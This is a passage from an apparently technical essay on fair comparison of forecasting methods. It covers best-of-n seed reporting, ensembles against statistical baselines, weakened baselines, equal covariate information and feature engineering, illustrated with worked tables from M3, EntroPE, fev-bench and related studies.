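Many researchers combine forecasts with the median instead of the mean, but the guarantee doesn't hold for the median. The median of the five forecasts is 105. Its squared error of 25 is larger than the classical method's, and its absolute error of 5 is larger than the average run's. However, the median protects against failed runs. If the last run had forecast 1,000 instead of 107, the mean would have been 281.6, but the median would still have been 105. An occasional training run can fail badly, so this protection is often worth losing the guarantee.

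### How much luck the best run contains

Suppose the scores of repeated runs are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The best of $n$ runs then has an expected score of

$$\mu-c_n s$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of runs. For an MSE with a mean of 0.400 and a standard deviation of 0.010:

| Runs | $c_n$ | Expected best score | Apparent improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
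| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.392 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.388 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.385 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.378 | 5.6% |

The network is the same in every row. An improvement of 2.9% would be enough for many published claims, but a deterministic baseline can't gain anything from choosing the best of five runs, because all five get the same score.

Reporting the best run also favours unstable methods. A network with a mean of 0.405 and a standard deviation of 0.020 is worse on average and less reliable than the one in the table, but its best of five runs is about 0.382, which beats 0.388. Two papers that both report the best of five runs can therefore be compared fairly only if their methods are equally stable.

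The effect of choosing the best seed also depends on whether the researcher picks one seed for the whole study or a separate one for each cell of the table. Seven datasets and four horizons give 28 cells. If luck is independent across cells and $s$ is 0.010 in each, choosing the best of five seeds separately in every cell lowers the overall average by 0.012. Choosing the single seed with the best overall average lowers it by only 0.002, because each seed's good and bad luck largely cancel across cells.

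The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If a language model's Brier scores across ten equally reasonable prompts have a standard deviation of 0.010, the best score will be about 0.015 below the average. A researcher can avoid this problem by using validation data to choose the seed or prompt, then reporting its test score, whatever it is.

These figures assume a roughly normal distribution. When some runs fail outright, as TimeMixer's did on exchange rates in the study by Brigato and colleagues, the mean can differ from the best run by far more than any value of $c_n$ implies.

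### EntroPE and the best of five seeds

EntroPE is a transformer that cuts a series into patches of varying length, starting a new patch where a small auxiliary network's prediction of the next value becomes much less certain. Alsree, Roberts and Zohren (2026), in *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting*, proposed another way to place the boundaries and compared the two methods. They averaged three seeds for both, and note that EntroPE's published results are the best of five seeds.

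In *EntroPE*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2025) disclose their best-of-five selection twice, in the description of their experiments and in an appendix. They do not specify whether the same seed had to be used for all datasets. They took many rivals' scores, including those of PatchTST, from the paper that introduced TimeKAN, another network, and ran other rivals themselves. They mention no best-of-five selection for any rival, though they did try four configurations of one, FilterTS, and kept the most accurate.

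In a later version of the paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues moved the best-seed results to an appendix and reported averages over three seeds for seven of eight datasets. This allows three comparisons of EntroPE's lead over PatchTST, the fixed-patch network it modifies. Each cell below gives EntroPE's MSE, then PatchTST's, then the lead calculated from them. All results use a 96-step lookback window and are averaged over four horizons. The electricity-transformer (ETT) readings are hourly (h) or every 15 minutes (m).

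| Dataset | First version (EntroPE best of five) | Later version (EntroPE mean of three) | Rerun by Alsree and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 | 0.416 / 0.516, 19% | 0.427 / 0.461, 7% | 0.438 / 0.449, 2% |
| ETTh2 | 0.366 / 0.391, 6% | 0.369 / 0.395, 7% | 0.381 / 0.382, 0% |
| ETTm1 | 0.378 / 0.406, 7% | 0.379 / 0.396, 4% | 0.386 / 0.388, 1% |
| ETTm2 | 0.286 / 0.290, 1% | 0.285 / 0.294, 3% | 0.294 / 0.291, −1% |
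| Weather | 0.242 / 0.265, 9% | 0.247 / 0.256, 4% | 0.249 / 0.259, 4% |
| Electricity | 0.182 / 0.216, 16% | 0.193 / 0.201, 4% | 0.196 / 0.204, 4% |

The average lead falls from about 10% to 5% and then to 2%. Most of the fall on ETTh1 comes from removing PatchTST's copied score rather than from the best-of-five reporting. Between the two versions, PatchTST's error there fell by 0.055, while EntroPE's rose by 0.011. The later version gives EntroPE a standard deviation over seeds of 0.004 on ETTh1, so picking the best of five should lower its error by about 0.005. On Electricity the standard deviation is 0.001, far too small for seed selection to explain a rise of 0.011. The settings or the code probably changed as well.

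Reporting the best score instead of the average can change which model ranks first, even when the gain is only 0.005. In the first version, EntroPE led TimeKAN by 0.002 on each of ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather. Replacing EntroPE's best scores with its later averages puts TimeKAN ahead on ETTh1 and Weather. This comparison assumes that TimeKAN's scores are also averages, which they may not be.

The rerun also has weaknesses. Alsree and colleagues used EntroPE's released code and published settings, but they had a competing method to promote, and they mention three-seed averages for EntroPE but not for PatchTST, so a difference of 0.001 on ETTh2 means very little. Both reruns show that the original 19% and 16% were much too high.

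### Ensembles of networks

Best-seed reporting is hard to defend, and Abeywickrama and colleagues dropped it. Ensembles are harder to judge, because the averaged forecast is an actual forecast that anyone can reproduce.

*N-BEATS* (Oreshkin et al., 2019) introduced a network that became a standard reference for forecasting without covariates. Its main results use the median forecast of 180 networks, which differ in their starting weights, lookback windows and the error measure used in training. On the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, the strongest version had an sMAPE of 11.135. The competition's winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had 11.374, and the best purely statistical entry had 11.986.

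N-BEATS therefore beat the statistical entry by 7%, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the network's design and how much from combining so many copies. According to Makridakis and colleagues, the individual networks were relatively inaccurate. The strongest rivals to N-BEATS in M4 were combinations too. The runner-up, at 11.720, used machine learning to choose weights for several statistical methods. The label "best statistical" is somewhat unfair to classical methods, because that entry ranked eighth, while a median of four simple statistical methods ranked sixth.

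The 2022 follow-up study by Makridakis and colleagues contains enough detail to separate some of these effects. They tuned four types of network: DeepAR (recurrent), a plain feed-forward network, a transformer and WaveNet (convolutional). They trained each type 50 times with different random seeds and took the median of its 50 forecasts. The full ensemble used the median forecast of all 200 networks. Their main baseline was the median of the ARIMA and ETS forecasts.

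So even the scores reported for a single type of network, such as DeepAR, come from an ensemble of 50 models. None of the four types beat the statistical combination on the 1,045 long monthly series, even with this averaging over seeds, and a user who trains DeepAR only once should expect a worse score.

The networks did better than the statistical combination across all 3,003 series of the M3 competition. The combination had an sMAPE of 13.04, compared with 12.71 for DeepAR's 50 networks and 12.27 for the full ensemble, which led by 5.9%. The lead was similar, at 6.7%, when Makridakis and colleagues repeated the test from two successive forecast origins.

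Part of the networks' 5.9% lead comes from combining forecasts. ARIMA and ETS had sMAPEs of 13.94 and 13.34, which average 13.64, and combining them brought the error 4.4% below that average. The four types of network averaged 13.37, and combining them brought the error 8.2% below that. Before the four types were combined, their average error was only 2% lower than that of ARIMA and ETS, and even that includes the gain from using 50 seeds for each type.

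To address the objection that four kinds of network had faced two statistical methods, the study also combined the networks in pairs. Every pair beat the statistical combination, by between 0.4% and 6.1%. The best pair, DeepAR with the feed-forward network, scored 12.25, slightly better than all four together. Pairing equalises the number of kinds of model, but each pair still contains 100 trained networks, against two statistical fits per series.

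The comparison was also unequal because the software fitted ARIMA and ETS to minimise the error one step ahead, while the networks learned to forecast the whole horizon. On the long monthly series, the network ensemble was 8.1% less accurate than the statistical combination one month ahead and 8.4% more accurate 18 months ahead. To test whether the difference in training explained this pattern, Makridakis and colleagues refitted Holt's method, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend, to minimise the average error over all 18 months. It became less accurate at short horizons and more accurate at long ones. A baseline could also have been fitted to the whole horizon with little extra effort.

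The network ensemble took two weeks of computing, plus another 7,289 hours of tuning, while the statistical combination took 78 minutes. Much of that computing added little accuracy, since about 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200. This fits the formula above, in which going from 75 runs to 200 removes less than 1% of $\sigma^2$.

### The charge that baselines are weakened

Hyndman complained that papers on foundation models routinely beat weakened baselines, "under-tuned or de-ensembled versions of classical methods", before claiming victory. An under-tuned baseline runs with poor settings, and a de-ensembled one runs without the methods it was combined with to make it strong. For instance, a paper might justify including a classical baseline by citing the good record of statistical combinations in the M competitions, and then run ARIMA alone.

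Hyndman credits the criticism to Bergmeir's 2024 article *LLMs and Foundational Models*, which he summarises as finding statistical benchmarks that are poorly implemented, highly selective or missing. Bergmeir also argued in a 2024 conference talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models*, that common but inadequate ways of evaluating these models can hide their limits. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*, which re-implements several networks for a common test, also lists suboptimal statistical models among the faults of current benchmarks.

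The critics have a stake in classical methods. Hyndman co-wrote the automatic ARIMA and ETS procedures that many studies use as baselines, and Bergmeir has published a bagged version of ETS. But their criticism is easy to check against individual papers.

The first version of *EntroPE* is not about a foundation model, but it is a useful test because it compares its network with 14 others and concludes that it improves accuracy. None of the 14 is a classical method; the closest is the linear network DLinear. Classical baselines are therefore absent, rather than under-tuned or de-ensembled, and absence is the worst fault on Bergmeir's list. *N-BEATS* does much better because it compares an ensemble with the strongest combinations in M4, and fev-bench includes a combination of statistical methods. "Routinely" may describe the literature fairly, but it does not fit every well-known paper.

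The M3 results show roughly how much the choice of baseline affects the comparison. The sMAPE of the 200 networks is 12.27 in every row below.

| Statistical baseline | sMAPE on 3,003 series | Lead of the 200 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARIMA alone | 13.94 | 12.0% |
| ETS alone | 13.34 | 8.0% |
| Theta | 13.05 | 6.0% |
| Median of ARIMA and ETS | 13.04 | 5.9% |
| Optimised Theta (DOTM, 2016) | 12.90 | 4.9% |
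| EXP (2019) | 12.71 | 3.5% |

A paper that replaced the ensemble baseline with ARIMA alone would have reported twice the lead that Makridakis and colleagues did. The networks outperform the baselines in every row, so weak baselines do not explain the whole result.

The last row may not be the true figure, though, because picking the lowest score from a list of published baselines again means choosing the best of $n$, this time in favour of the classical side. The M3 test values have also been public since 2000, so the researchers who built the newer methods, statistical and neural alike, could have known which ideas worked on these series. A fair comparison uses a baseline that the researcher names before seeing any test scores.

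### What the baseline may have in return

Supporters of network ensembles reasonably argue that a buyer cares about the forecast that arrives, so if it comes from 200 networks, those 200 networks are the product. Combining forecasts has improved accuracy in all the M competitions, and commercial services do it automatically. Nixtla, a forecasting software company that compared Amazon Forecast with its own statistical tools, says the service applies a combination of algorithms to each series, with ARIMA among the candidates. Forbidding ensembles would also penalise networks for their sensitivity to random starting weights, which averaging easily removes.

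I think this reply succeeds for claims about systems. It does not support the claim that a new architecture forecasts better than exponential smoothing, because the ensemble changes both the architecture and the use of combining. A test of that claim should compare the average score of single runs with the score of a single statistical method, and the ensemble with a statistical ensemble. If the network is more accurate only in the second comparison, its advantage depends on combining forecasts.

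A statistical ensemble has to consist of different methods, such as ETS, ARIMA and Theta, since copies of one method give identical forecasts. It need not contain as many models as the neural ensemble. In *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of combined demand forecasts, two or three models were often enough for near-optimal accuracy. A researcher who picks the networks by their validation errors should pick the statistical methods the same way and combine both sets of forecasts by the same rule, whether mean, median or fitted weights.

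Bagging can also give a classical baseline varied forecasts to average, but the gains are uncertain. In the M3 results that Makridakis and colleagues collected, bagged ETS was more accurate than ordinary ETS on monthly series (sMAPE of 13.64 against 14.14) but less accurate on yearly series (17.89 against 17.00) and quarterly series (10.13 against 9.68). Resampling short histories may add more error than averaging removes, so researchers who can use bagging in a baseline should also be able to omit it when the ordinary method does better on the validation data.

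## Giving every method the same information

Combining forecasts by the same rule on both sides does not make a comparison fair if only one side has tomorrow's weather forecast. Every method should also have the same information set, meaning everything a forecaster may use at the moment it makes the forecast. For series $i$ at time $T$, with a horizon of $H$ steps, the information set is

$$\mathcal{I}_{i,T}=\{\,y_{i,1:T},\;p_{i,1:T},\;k_{i,1:T+H},\;s_i,\;\mathcal{D}_T\,\}$$

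| Symbol | Meaning | Example for next-day electricity demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $y_{i,1:T}$ | The series' own past | Hourly demand up to midnight |
| $p_{i,1:T}$ | Covariates known only up to now | Recorded temperature up to midnight |
| $k_{i,1:T+H}$ | Covariates known in advance | Public holidays, the hour of the day, tonight's weather forecast for tomorrow |
| $s_i$ | Static covariates | The region |
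| $\mathcal{D}_T$ | Other series used in training | Demand in other regions up to midnight |

Inputs match when every method has access to the same five parts. A method doesn't have to use all of them, since an irrelevant covariate can make its forecasts worse, but developers should use validation errors to decide what to leave out. The other series in $\mathcal{D}_T$ are easy to overlook because they shape a network's weights during training but are not passed to it when it makes a forecast.

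### What the forecaster knew at the time

Datasets usually contain the weather that actually occurred. If a researcher gives a model the recorded temperature for the hours it has to forecast, the model has information that nobody had at the time. Suppose electricity demand follows

$$y=a+bw+e$$

where $w$ is the temperature and $e$ is everything else that affects demand. In winter, each degree changes demand by 50 megawatts, and $e$ has a standard deviation of 60 megawatts. The temperature varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and the errors of the weather forecast have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If $e$ is unrelated to the weather and the model has the correct $a$ and $b$, its accuracy depends only on its temperature data:

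| Temperature data | Expected squared error | Value | Square root (megawatts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal average only | $60^2+50^2\times 4^2$ | 43,600 | 209 |
| Weather forecast | $60^2+50^2\times 2^2$ | 13,600 | 117 |
| Recorded weather | $60^2$ | 3,600 | 60 |

A real weather forecast reduces the typical error by 44%, while recorded weather reduces it by 71%. A network with recorded weather would have about half the error of a regression with the weather forecast, even if both used the same formula.

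Researchers can avoid this by using archived weather forecasts issued before each test window began. Archived forecasts are also better for training, since a model trained on recorded weather may rely too heavily on weather forecasts that are often wrong. Without an archive, researchers can either supply temperatures only up to the forecast origin or give every method the recorded values and describe the result as a test with perfect weather information. The second option treats the methods equally, but it makes those that use temperature look too accurate. The ranking may also change with real weather forecasts, because temperature errors reduce accuracy more for methods that react strongly to temperature.

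This problem may affect fev-bench. Shchur and colleagues treat weather as known in advance in several tasks, including those on European electricity load and Italian air quality, but they don't say whether the values are records or forecasts. The load data use weather from Renewables.ninja, a service that reconstructs past weather, so the values are probably not forecasts that were available at the time. If they aren't, part of the benefit from covariates on these tasks would disappear in real use.

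Revised statistics cause a similar problem. Agencies often correct economic figures after publishing them, and fev-bench uses the August 2025 version of a database of monthly US indicators. A test forecast from 2010 therefore starts from figures that may include later corrections. All methods receive the same corrected history, so the comparison between them remains fair, although their scores might have been different with the figures available at the time.

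### Separating information from method

When only the new method has covariates, its lead combines the effect of the method with the effect of the data. Two more tests are enough to separate them. Write $O$ and $N$ for the errors of the old and new methods without covariates, and $O^+$ and $N^+$ for their errors with them:

| | Without covariates | With covariates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old method | $O$ | $O^+$ |
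| New method | $N$ | $N^+$ |

The unequal comparison reports only the gap $O-N^+$. We can get from $O$ to $N^+$ by giving the old method covariates and then changing the method:

$$O-N^+=\underbrace{(O-O^+)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{(O^+-N^+)}_{\text{method}}$$

We can also change the method and then add the covariates:

$$O-N^+=\underbrace{(O-N)}_{\text{method}}+\underbrace{(N-N^+)}_{\text{information}}$$

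Both equations are correct, but they give the same split only if covariates reduce the two methods' errors by the same amount.

In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) ran all four tests for several networks. They argue that published comparisons differ in too many ways at once, so they changed one design choice at a time. Their four datasets contain hourly electricity use by 321 customers, 21 weather measurements from Germany, road occupancy at 862 sensors in San Francisco and output from 137 solar plants. They used the first 70% of each dataset for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. They trained every network with three seeds.

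For the covariate test, they added calendar information, such as the time of day, to DLinear, PatchTST and Crossformer, which don't originally use it. They removed it from iTransformer, which does, and from their own plain transformer. The two versions of each network had identical settings. Each cell gives the average MSE without covariates and then with them, for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
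| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DLinear | 0.195 / 0.193 | 0.196 / 0.199 | 0.648 / 0.609 | 0.285 / 0.246 |
| PatchTST | 0.134 / 0.128 | 0.180 / 0.174 | 0.383 / 0.355 | 0.225 / 0.196 |
| iTransformer | 0.167 / 0.154 | 0.176 / 0.170 | 0.444 / 0.409 | 0.221 / 0.197 |
| Crossformer | 0.141 / 0.139 | 0.154 / 0.154 | 0.540 / 0.548 | 0.177 / 0.176 |
| Plain transformer | 0.155 / 0.136 | 0.161 / 0.153 | 0.479 / 0.417 | 0.206 / 0.196 |

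Calendar information lowered the error in 17 of 20 cases, by as much as 14%. On the solar data, a comparison of the original designs would set PatchTST's 0.225 against iTransformer's 0.197, a lead of 12% for iTransformer. With covariates for both, PatchTST has 0.196 and the lead is gone. DLinear improves as well, but remains clearly behind. The splits are as follows:

| Old and new method | Gap | Covariates added first | Method changed first |
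| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PatchTST and iTransformer | 0.028 | Information 0.029, method −0.001 | Information 0.024, method 0.004 |
| DLinear and iTransformer | 0.088 | Information 0.039, method 0.049 | Information 0.024, method 0.064 |

For PatchTST, information explains nearly all of the gap in either order, and the remaining differences, attributed to the method, are too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation with three seeds. For DLinear, information explains 44% of the gap in one order and 27% in the other, because calendar data helped DLinear more than it helped iTransformer.

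The time of day is especially useful here because the networks' input window held only 96 ten-minute readings, or 16 hours. For the first eight hours of each forecast, the reading from the same time on the previous day fell outside that window. Without the time of day as an input, a network's prediction of when the sun would set had to be based on the recent curve. With a longer window, the same covariates might have helped less.

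On the weather data, iTransformer with covariates leads PatchTST without them by 0.010. Of that lead, 0.006 is attributed to the information and 0.004 to the method, whichever is changed first.

When the two orders give different results, they can be averaged into a single number, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This would attribute about 36% of DLinear's gap to information. But the average doesn't correspond to any comparison that someone could run. Users should compare $O^+$ with $N^+$ if they have the covariates, and $O$ with $N$ if they don't. Publishing all four errors lets readers make whichever comparison applies to them.

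### Other series as an input

Moretti and colleagues also tested different ways of sharing weights across series. A global model uses one set of weights for all series, and a local model fits separate weights for each. A hybrid shares most weights but adds a few that are specific to each series. These extra weights act like a static covariate because they let the network produce different forecasts for two customers whose recent demand looks the same. They don't help with series that were absent from training.

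Each cell below gives the MSE of the global version and then of the hybrid.

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iTransformer | 0.154 / 0.139 | 0.170 / 0.154 | 0.409 / 0.435 | 0.197 / 0.189 |
| TimeMixer | 0.180 / 0.151 | 0.178 / 0.164 | 0.463 / 0.464 | 0.367 / 0.366 |
| Crossformer | 0.146 / 0.141 | 0.164 / 0.154 | 0.512 / 0.540 | 0.166 / 0.177 |
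| Plain transformer | 0.151 / 0.136 | 0.177 / 0.153 | 0.392 / 0.417 | 0.205 / 0.196 |

Hybrids were better for every network on electricity and weather, while global versions were better or about equal on traffic. Choosing one or the other can reverse a ranking. On the electricity data, iTransformer leads TimeMixer by 8% when both are hybrids and by 14% when both are global. But the original TimeMixer is a hybrid and the original iTransformer is global, so TimeMixer appears to win when the originals are compared, with a score of 0.151 against 0.154. Moretti and colleagues found TimeMixer's series-specific weights in its code, inside a step that rescales the data, so a reader of the published results could easily have attributed the win to its architecture instead.

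The amount of training data can matter more than how a network shares its weights. In the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues, which favoured statistical methods, each neural network learned from a single series. The monthly series in M3 offer at most 126 values for training, which is plenty for exponential smoothing, with its few parameters, but very little for a network. Training one network on all 1,045 series would have given it roughly 100,000 values. The study therefore showed only that those networks forecast poorly when they learn from one short series, not that neural networks forecast poorly in general.

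Later networks that learned from many series did much better. The winner of the M4 competition gave each series its own smoothing parameters but trained a shared network across series. In their 2022 follow-up, Makridakis and colleagues also trained networks on many series together, and the combined networks beat the statistical combination on the same 1,045 series. Moretti and colleagues describe a consensus among forecasters that deep learning works when one network can learn from a large collection of related series. Comparing the two studies by Makridakis and colleagues does not isolate the benefit of training across series, because the follow-up also used newer architectures and averaged 200 networks.

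Moretti and colleagues tested pooling with a classical method, linear regression, by fitting one version with shared coefficients and another with separate coefficients for each series. With a window of 96 values, separate coefficients gave a lower MSE on electricity (0.184 against 0.195) and weather (0.161 against 0.195), and the two versions were nearly equal on traffic. With a longer window, which requires more coefficients, the shared version was better on traffic (0.410 against 0.426). These series have more than 17,000 values each, so there is less need to borrow data from other series than in M3. The 21 weather measurements also include different physical quantities, which are unlikely to follow one formula.

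On the weather data, the separate linear regressions had the lowest MSE of ten methods at all four horizons, ahead of PatchTST and TimeMixer, but not the lowest absolute error. On the traffic data, their MSE was 0.426, compared with 0.345 for PatchTST. A study that tested only one version of linear regression would have used too weak a baseline on one of these datasets.

Foundation models use far more outside data. *Tafsut* (2026), which presents a forecaster pretrained on artificial series, notes that Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and several other recent models learned from both real and artificial series. ETS cannot learn from such a collection because it has no shared weights to store what it learns. A foundation model's win over ETS therefore supports a claim about the whole system, including its pretraining data. To credit the architecture, researchers would have to pretrain another architecture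 on the same series and compare the two.

The pretraining data should also end before the test period, even if they don't include the test series. Hyndman warns that related series can reveal shocks that affected them all, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A model pretrained on one country's tourism figures for 2020 has an unfair advantage in forecasting another country's tourism from the end of 2019. An ARIMA model fitted to the second country's history up to 2019 has no such information.

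### Who receives the covariates in fev-bench

Most forecasting benchmarks contain no covariates. For example, none of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks includes them. Shchur and colleagues included covariates in 46 of their 100 tasks. Some covariates are known in advance in 30 tasks, known only up to the present in 24, and static in 19, and some tasks have more than one type. Their benchmark restores prices, promotions and other data that earlier collections had removed from well-known retail datasets.

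Covariates also helped TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for ordinary data tables to forecasting. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, its skill rose from 34.1% to 42.5%. This reduced its error by about 13%, compared with about 10% for Chronos-2. Shchur and colleagues conclude that most pretrained models lose accuracy by ignoring covariates.

According to *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts under different planned scenarios, most earlier foundation models needed further training before they could use covariates. The newest ones infer a covariate's effect from the examples in the history they receive, and they now lead the fev-bench leaderboard. In late October, *H2O.ai launches TimeH2O-v1 forecasting model, tops fev-bench* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that TimeH2O-v1 ranked first among 32 models by win rate, ahead of Timestral-209M and t0-gamma.

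The table below adds scores from *TimeRSI* (2026), which compares forecasting systems on fev-bench, and from The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026). Each score measures skill at forecasting nine quantiles, averaged over all 100 tasks.

| Model | Can use covariates | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimeH2O-v1 | Yes | 50.8% |
| TimesFM-3 | Yes | 49.0% |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 47.3% |
| t0-beta | Yes | 46.7% |
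| TiRex-2 | Yes | 45.5% |
| TiRex | No | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | No | 42.2% |
| Statistical ensemble | No | 20.7% |
| Seasonal naive | No | 0% |

*TimeRSI* proposes a system that uses AI agents to deploy foundation models, and this system scored 51.2%. TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3 improved on their predecessors, but their developers changed more than the handling of covariates, so the improvements do not measure the value of covariates.

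It is also unclear which baselines received the covariates. In the original evaluation, Chronos-2 received both the covariates known only up to the present and those known in advance. TabPFN-TS received only those known in advance, and the other pretrained models ignored them all. ETS, Theta and the statistical ensemble use only a series' own past values. But AutoARIMA, boosted trees and two of the trained networks, TFT and DeepAR, can use covariates, and Shchur and colleagues do not state whether they did. On a retail task with known promotions, beating boosted trees is evidence for a method only if the trees received the same covariates. Anyone citing the leaderboard as evidence that one method is better than another would need to check the code that ran each model.

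The statistical methods also received less of each series' history. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave them at most the last 1,000 values, while Chronos-2 could use up to 8,192. For data recorded every five minutes, 1,000 values cover about three and a half days, which is too short to contain a weekly pattern.

Still, covariates cannot explain all of the foundation models' lead over the statistical ensemble. TiRex uses none, yet its quantile error is about 28% lower than the ensemble's, and its MASE about 16% lower. Pretraining data and longer histories remain possible explanations, though pretraining on time series may not be essential. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a general model for data tables that had no fine-tuning on time series. Given calendar and seasonal inputs, the model ranked sixth among 29 methods, with a skill of about 44%.

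Overlap between training and test data also gives some models more information than others. Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report any fev-bench dataset they used in training, and replace the model's score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. TimesFM-2.5 had overlaps on 10 tasks and Moirai-2.0 on 28. Removing 10 affected tasks and leaving out Moirai-2.0 did not change the ranking of the other models. But the rule does not count the same data at another frequency as an overlap, so a model trained on hourly values can still be scored on their daily totals. *Tafsut* says evaluations should check for this kind of overlap.

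### When a model receives information but does not use it

A model can receive the same inputs as the others and still use them poorly. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models with leading indicators, covariates whose past values reveal the target's future. They made each indicator an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, then asked for a forecast of the next 48 steps, so a model only had to copy the correct answer from its input.

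Adding the indicator reduced Chronos-2's error on random walks from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value. Moirai and Toto also made little use of such indicators. This failure concerns covariates known only up to the present. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied the same information as a covariate known in advance, without a time shift, Chronos-2 forecast the series almost perfectly. Many covariates in fev-bench are known in advance, so Chronos-2's gains there are compatible with these results.

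The researchers then used real data to compare Chronos-2 with a DLinear model with only 840 parameters. One task was to forecast the flow of the Delaware River for the next 14 hours, using two gauges about 100 miles apart. Changes at the upstream gauge reach the downstream one after roughly 14 hours. The other task used NVIDIA's share price, with actual future prices as the indicator. Investors can't know future prices, so this task tests only whether a model can use a perfect signal. The table gives the MASE.

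| Task | Model | Without indicator | With indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| NVIDIA | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| NVIDIA | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

On the river data, Chronos-2 has a 19% lower error than DLinear when neither model has the upstream gauge, but the two nearly tie when both do. If only Chronos-2 had received the gauge, its error would have been 2.08 lower than DLinear's. Splitting that gap by adding the gauge to DLinear first attributes 2.13 to information, more than the whole gap. Changing the method first attributes only 0.42 to information and 1.66 to the method. Someone who published only one of these splits could therefore attribute the lead either entirely to the gauge or mostly to the method.

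DLinear had an advantage because it trained on these series and could learn the 14-hour delay, while Chronos-2 had to infer the delay from the history in its input. Further training Chronos-2 on series with leading indicators reduced its error relative to the last-value rule by 24%, so its architecture can make some use of them. Training it on all 28 types of artificial series together helped only marginally. Two real datasets are too few to rank the models in general, but they show that a foundation model that leads without covariates may lose that lead once a small linear model gets a useful covariate.

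Even covariates known in advance can mislead a model if their future values are unlike their past ones. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, tested six foundation models on 88,476 series in which the covariates represented actions or exposures, such as drug doses. In 52 of 54 comparisons, error was higher when future values went beyond the past range or introduced a new treatment than when they stayed within that range. These results are a reason to include new covariate values in a comparison. They don't show that classical methods handle such values better, because the study did not test those methods and a regression would also have to extrapolate.

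### Contests between systems and tests of components

Developers of new methods can object that matching inputs removes the advantage they worked for. If prices, promotions and weather are easy to add to a network but cannot be added to ETS, that is a real merit of the network. A retailer gains nothing from a comparison that leaves next week's promotions out of the network's inputs.

There is also a case for contests in which entrants use whatever helps and only the final accuracy counts. Moretti and colleagues disagree with this view but give good examples in its favour. ImageNet, a contest in recognising photographs, and CASP, a regular test of protein structure prediction, led to rapid progress without anyone first explaining which part of each winning system was responsible. In forecasting, the M competitions helped show that training one network across many series works. Components may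 also depend on each other, so testing each one alone would miss their combined effect.

Moretti and colleagues reply that a method can do well in a contest even if one of its components contributes nothing. iTransformer's main idea is an attention mechanism that combines information from different series. They replaced it with simple layers that process each series separately, and the MSE 96 steps ahead was about the same on electricity and weather, slightly lower on traffic, and 7% lower on solar. At the longest horizon, attention did help on electricity for two of the three window lengths they tested. Other researchers could not have told from a good contest score for iTransformer whether to copy its attention mechanism.

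They also argue that better datasets and equal tuning would not be enough. Two well-tuned networks on excellent data can still differ in their covariates and in how they share weights, and either difference can reverse the ranking. They propose a standard form on which developers list such choices, so that readers do not have to search the code.

Contests are still useful to buyers, but they support only claims about whole systems. A claim about a method needs the component tests, which take little extra work here because filling in the two-by-two table means running two more versions.

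To find out whether it needs a network to make use of promotions, a retailer should compare the network with a regression that has the same promotion calendar. A win over ETS does not show that the network is needed, because ETS cannot take the calendar as an input.

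## Unequal feature engineering

Two methods can receive the same promotion calendar and still have different usable features. If the calendar is a list of dates, a regression can't use it until somebody turns it into a column that is 1 on promotion days and 0 on all others. The inputs are unequal if only the network gets that column.

Many features, such as last week's demand, the logarithm of demand or the day of the week, add no new information because anyone can compute them from a demand series and its timestamps. A flag for Easter Monday does add information, because it requires a holiday calendar. Giving every method the same raw data equalizes access to the calendar, but the data may still be prepared more thoroughly for some methods than for others.

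### A linear model of demand at six in the evening

Suppose that at midnight an electricity company forecasts the next day's hourly demand, using a separate linear regression for each hour. Demand at 6 p.m. is an average level plus four unrelated parts: the effects of weekends, public holidays and temperature, and everything else. Weekends lower demand by 210 megawatts, as do public holidays, which fall on about 2.3% of days. Demand rises by the same amount for each degree below or above 16°C, because people heat their homes in the cold and cool them in the heat.

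| Part of demand | Variance | Correlation 1 day apart | 6 days apart | 7 days apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekend | 9,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Public holiday | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature | 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Write $c_k$ for the covariance between demand values $k$ days apart, which is the sum over the four parts of variance times correlation. A regression on yesterday's value and last week's value has the best weights $b_1$ and $b_7$ when

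$$c_0b_1+c_6b_7=c_1 \qquad c_6b_1+c_0b_7=c_7$$

and its expected squared error is then $c_0-b_1c_1-b_7c_7$. Here $c_0$ is 17,000, $c_1$ is 7,700, $c_6$ is 5,600 and $c_7$ is 11,900. The weights come out at 0.25 and 0.62, and the squared error at 7,727.

Each further feature removes one part of demand from these sums, provided the regression has that feature for the target day, yesterday and the same day last week. The table below shows the errors, assuming an exact weather forecast. The last column is the root mean squared error (RMSE) in megawatts.

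| Inputs, added one after another | Expected squared error | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
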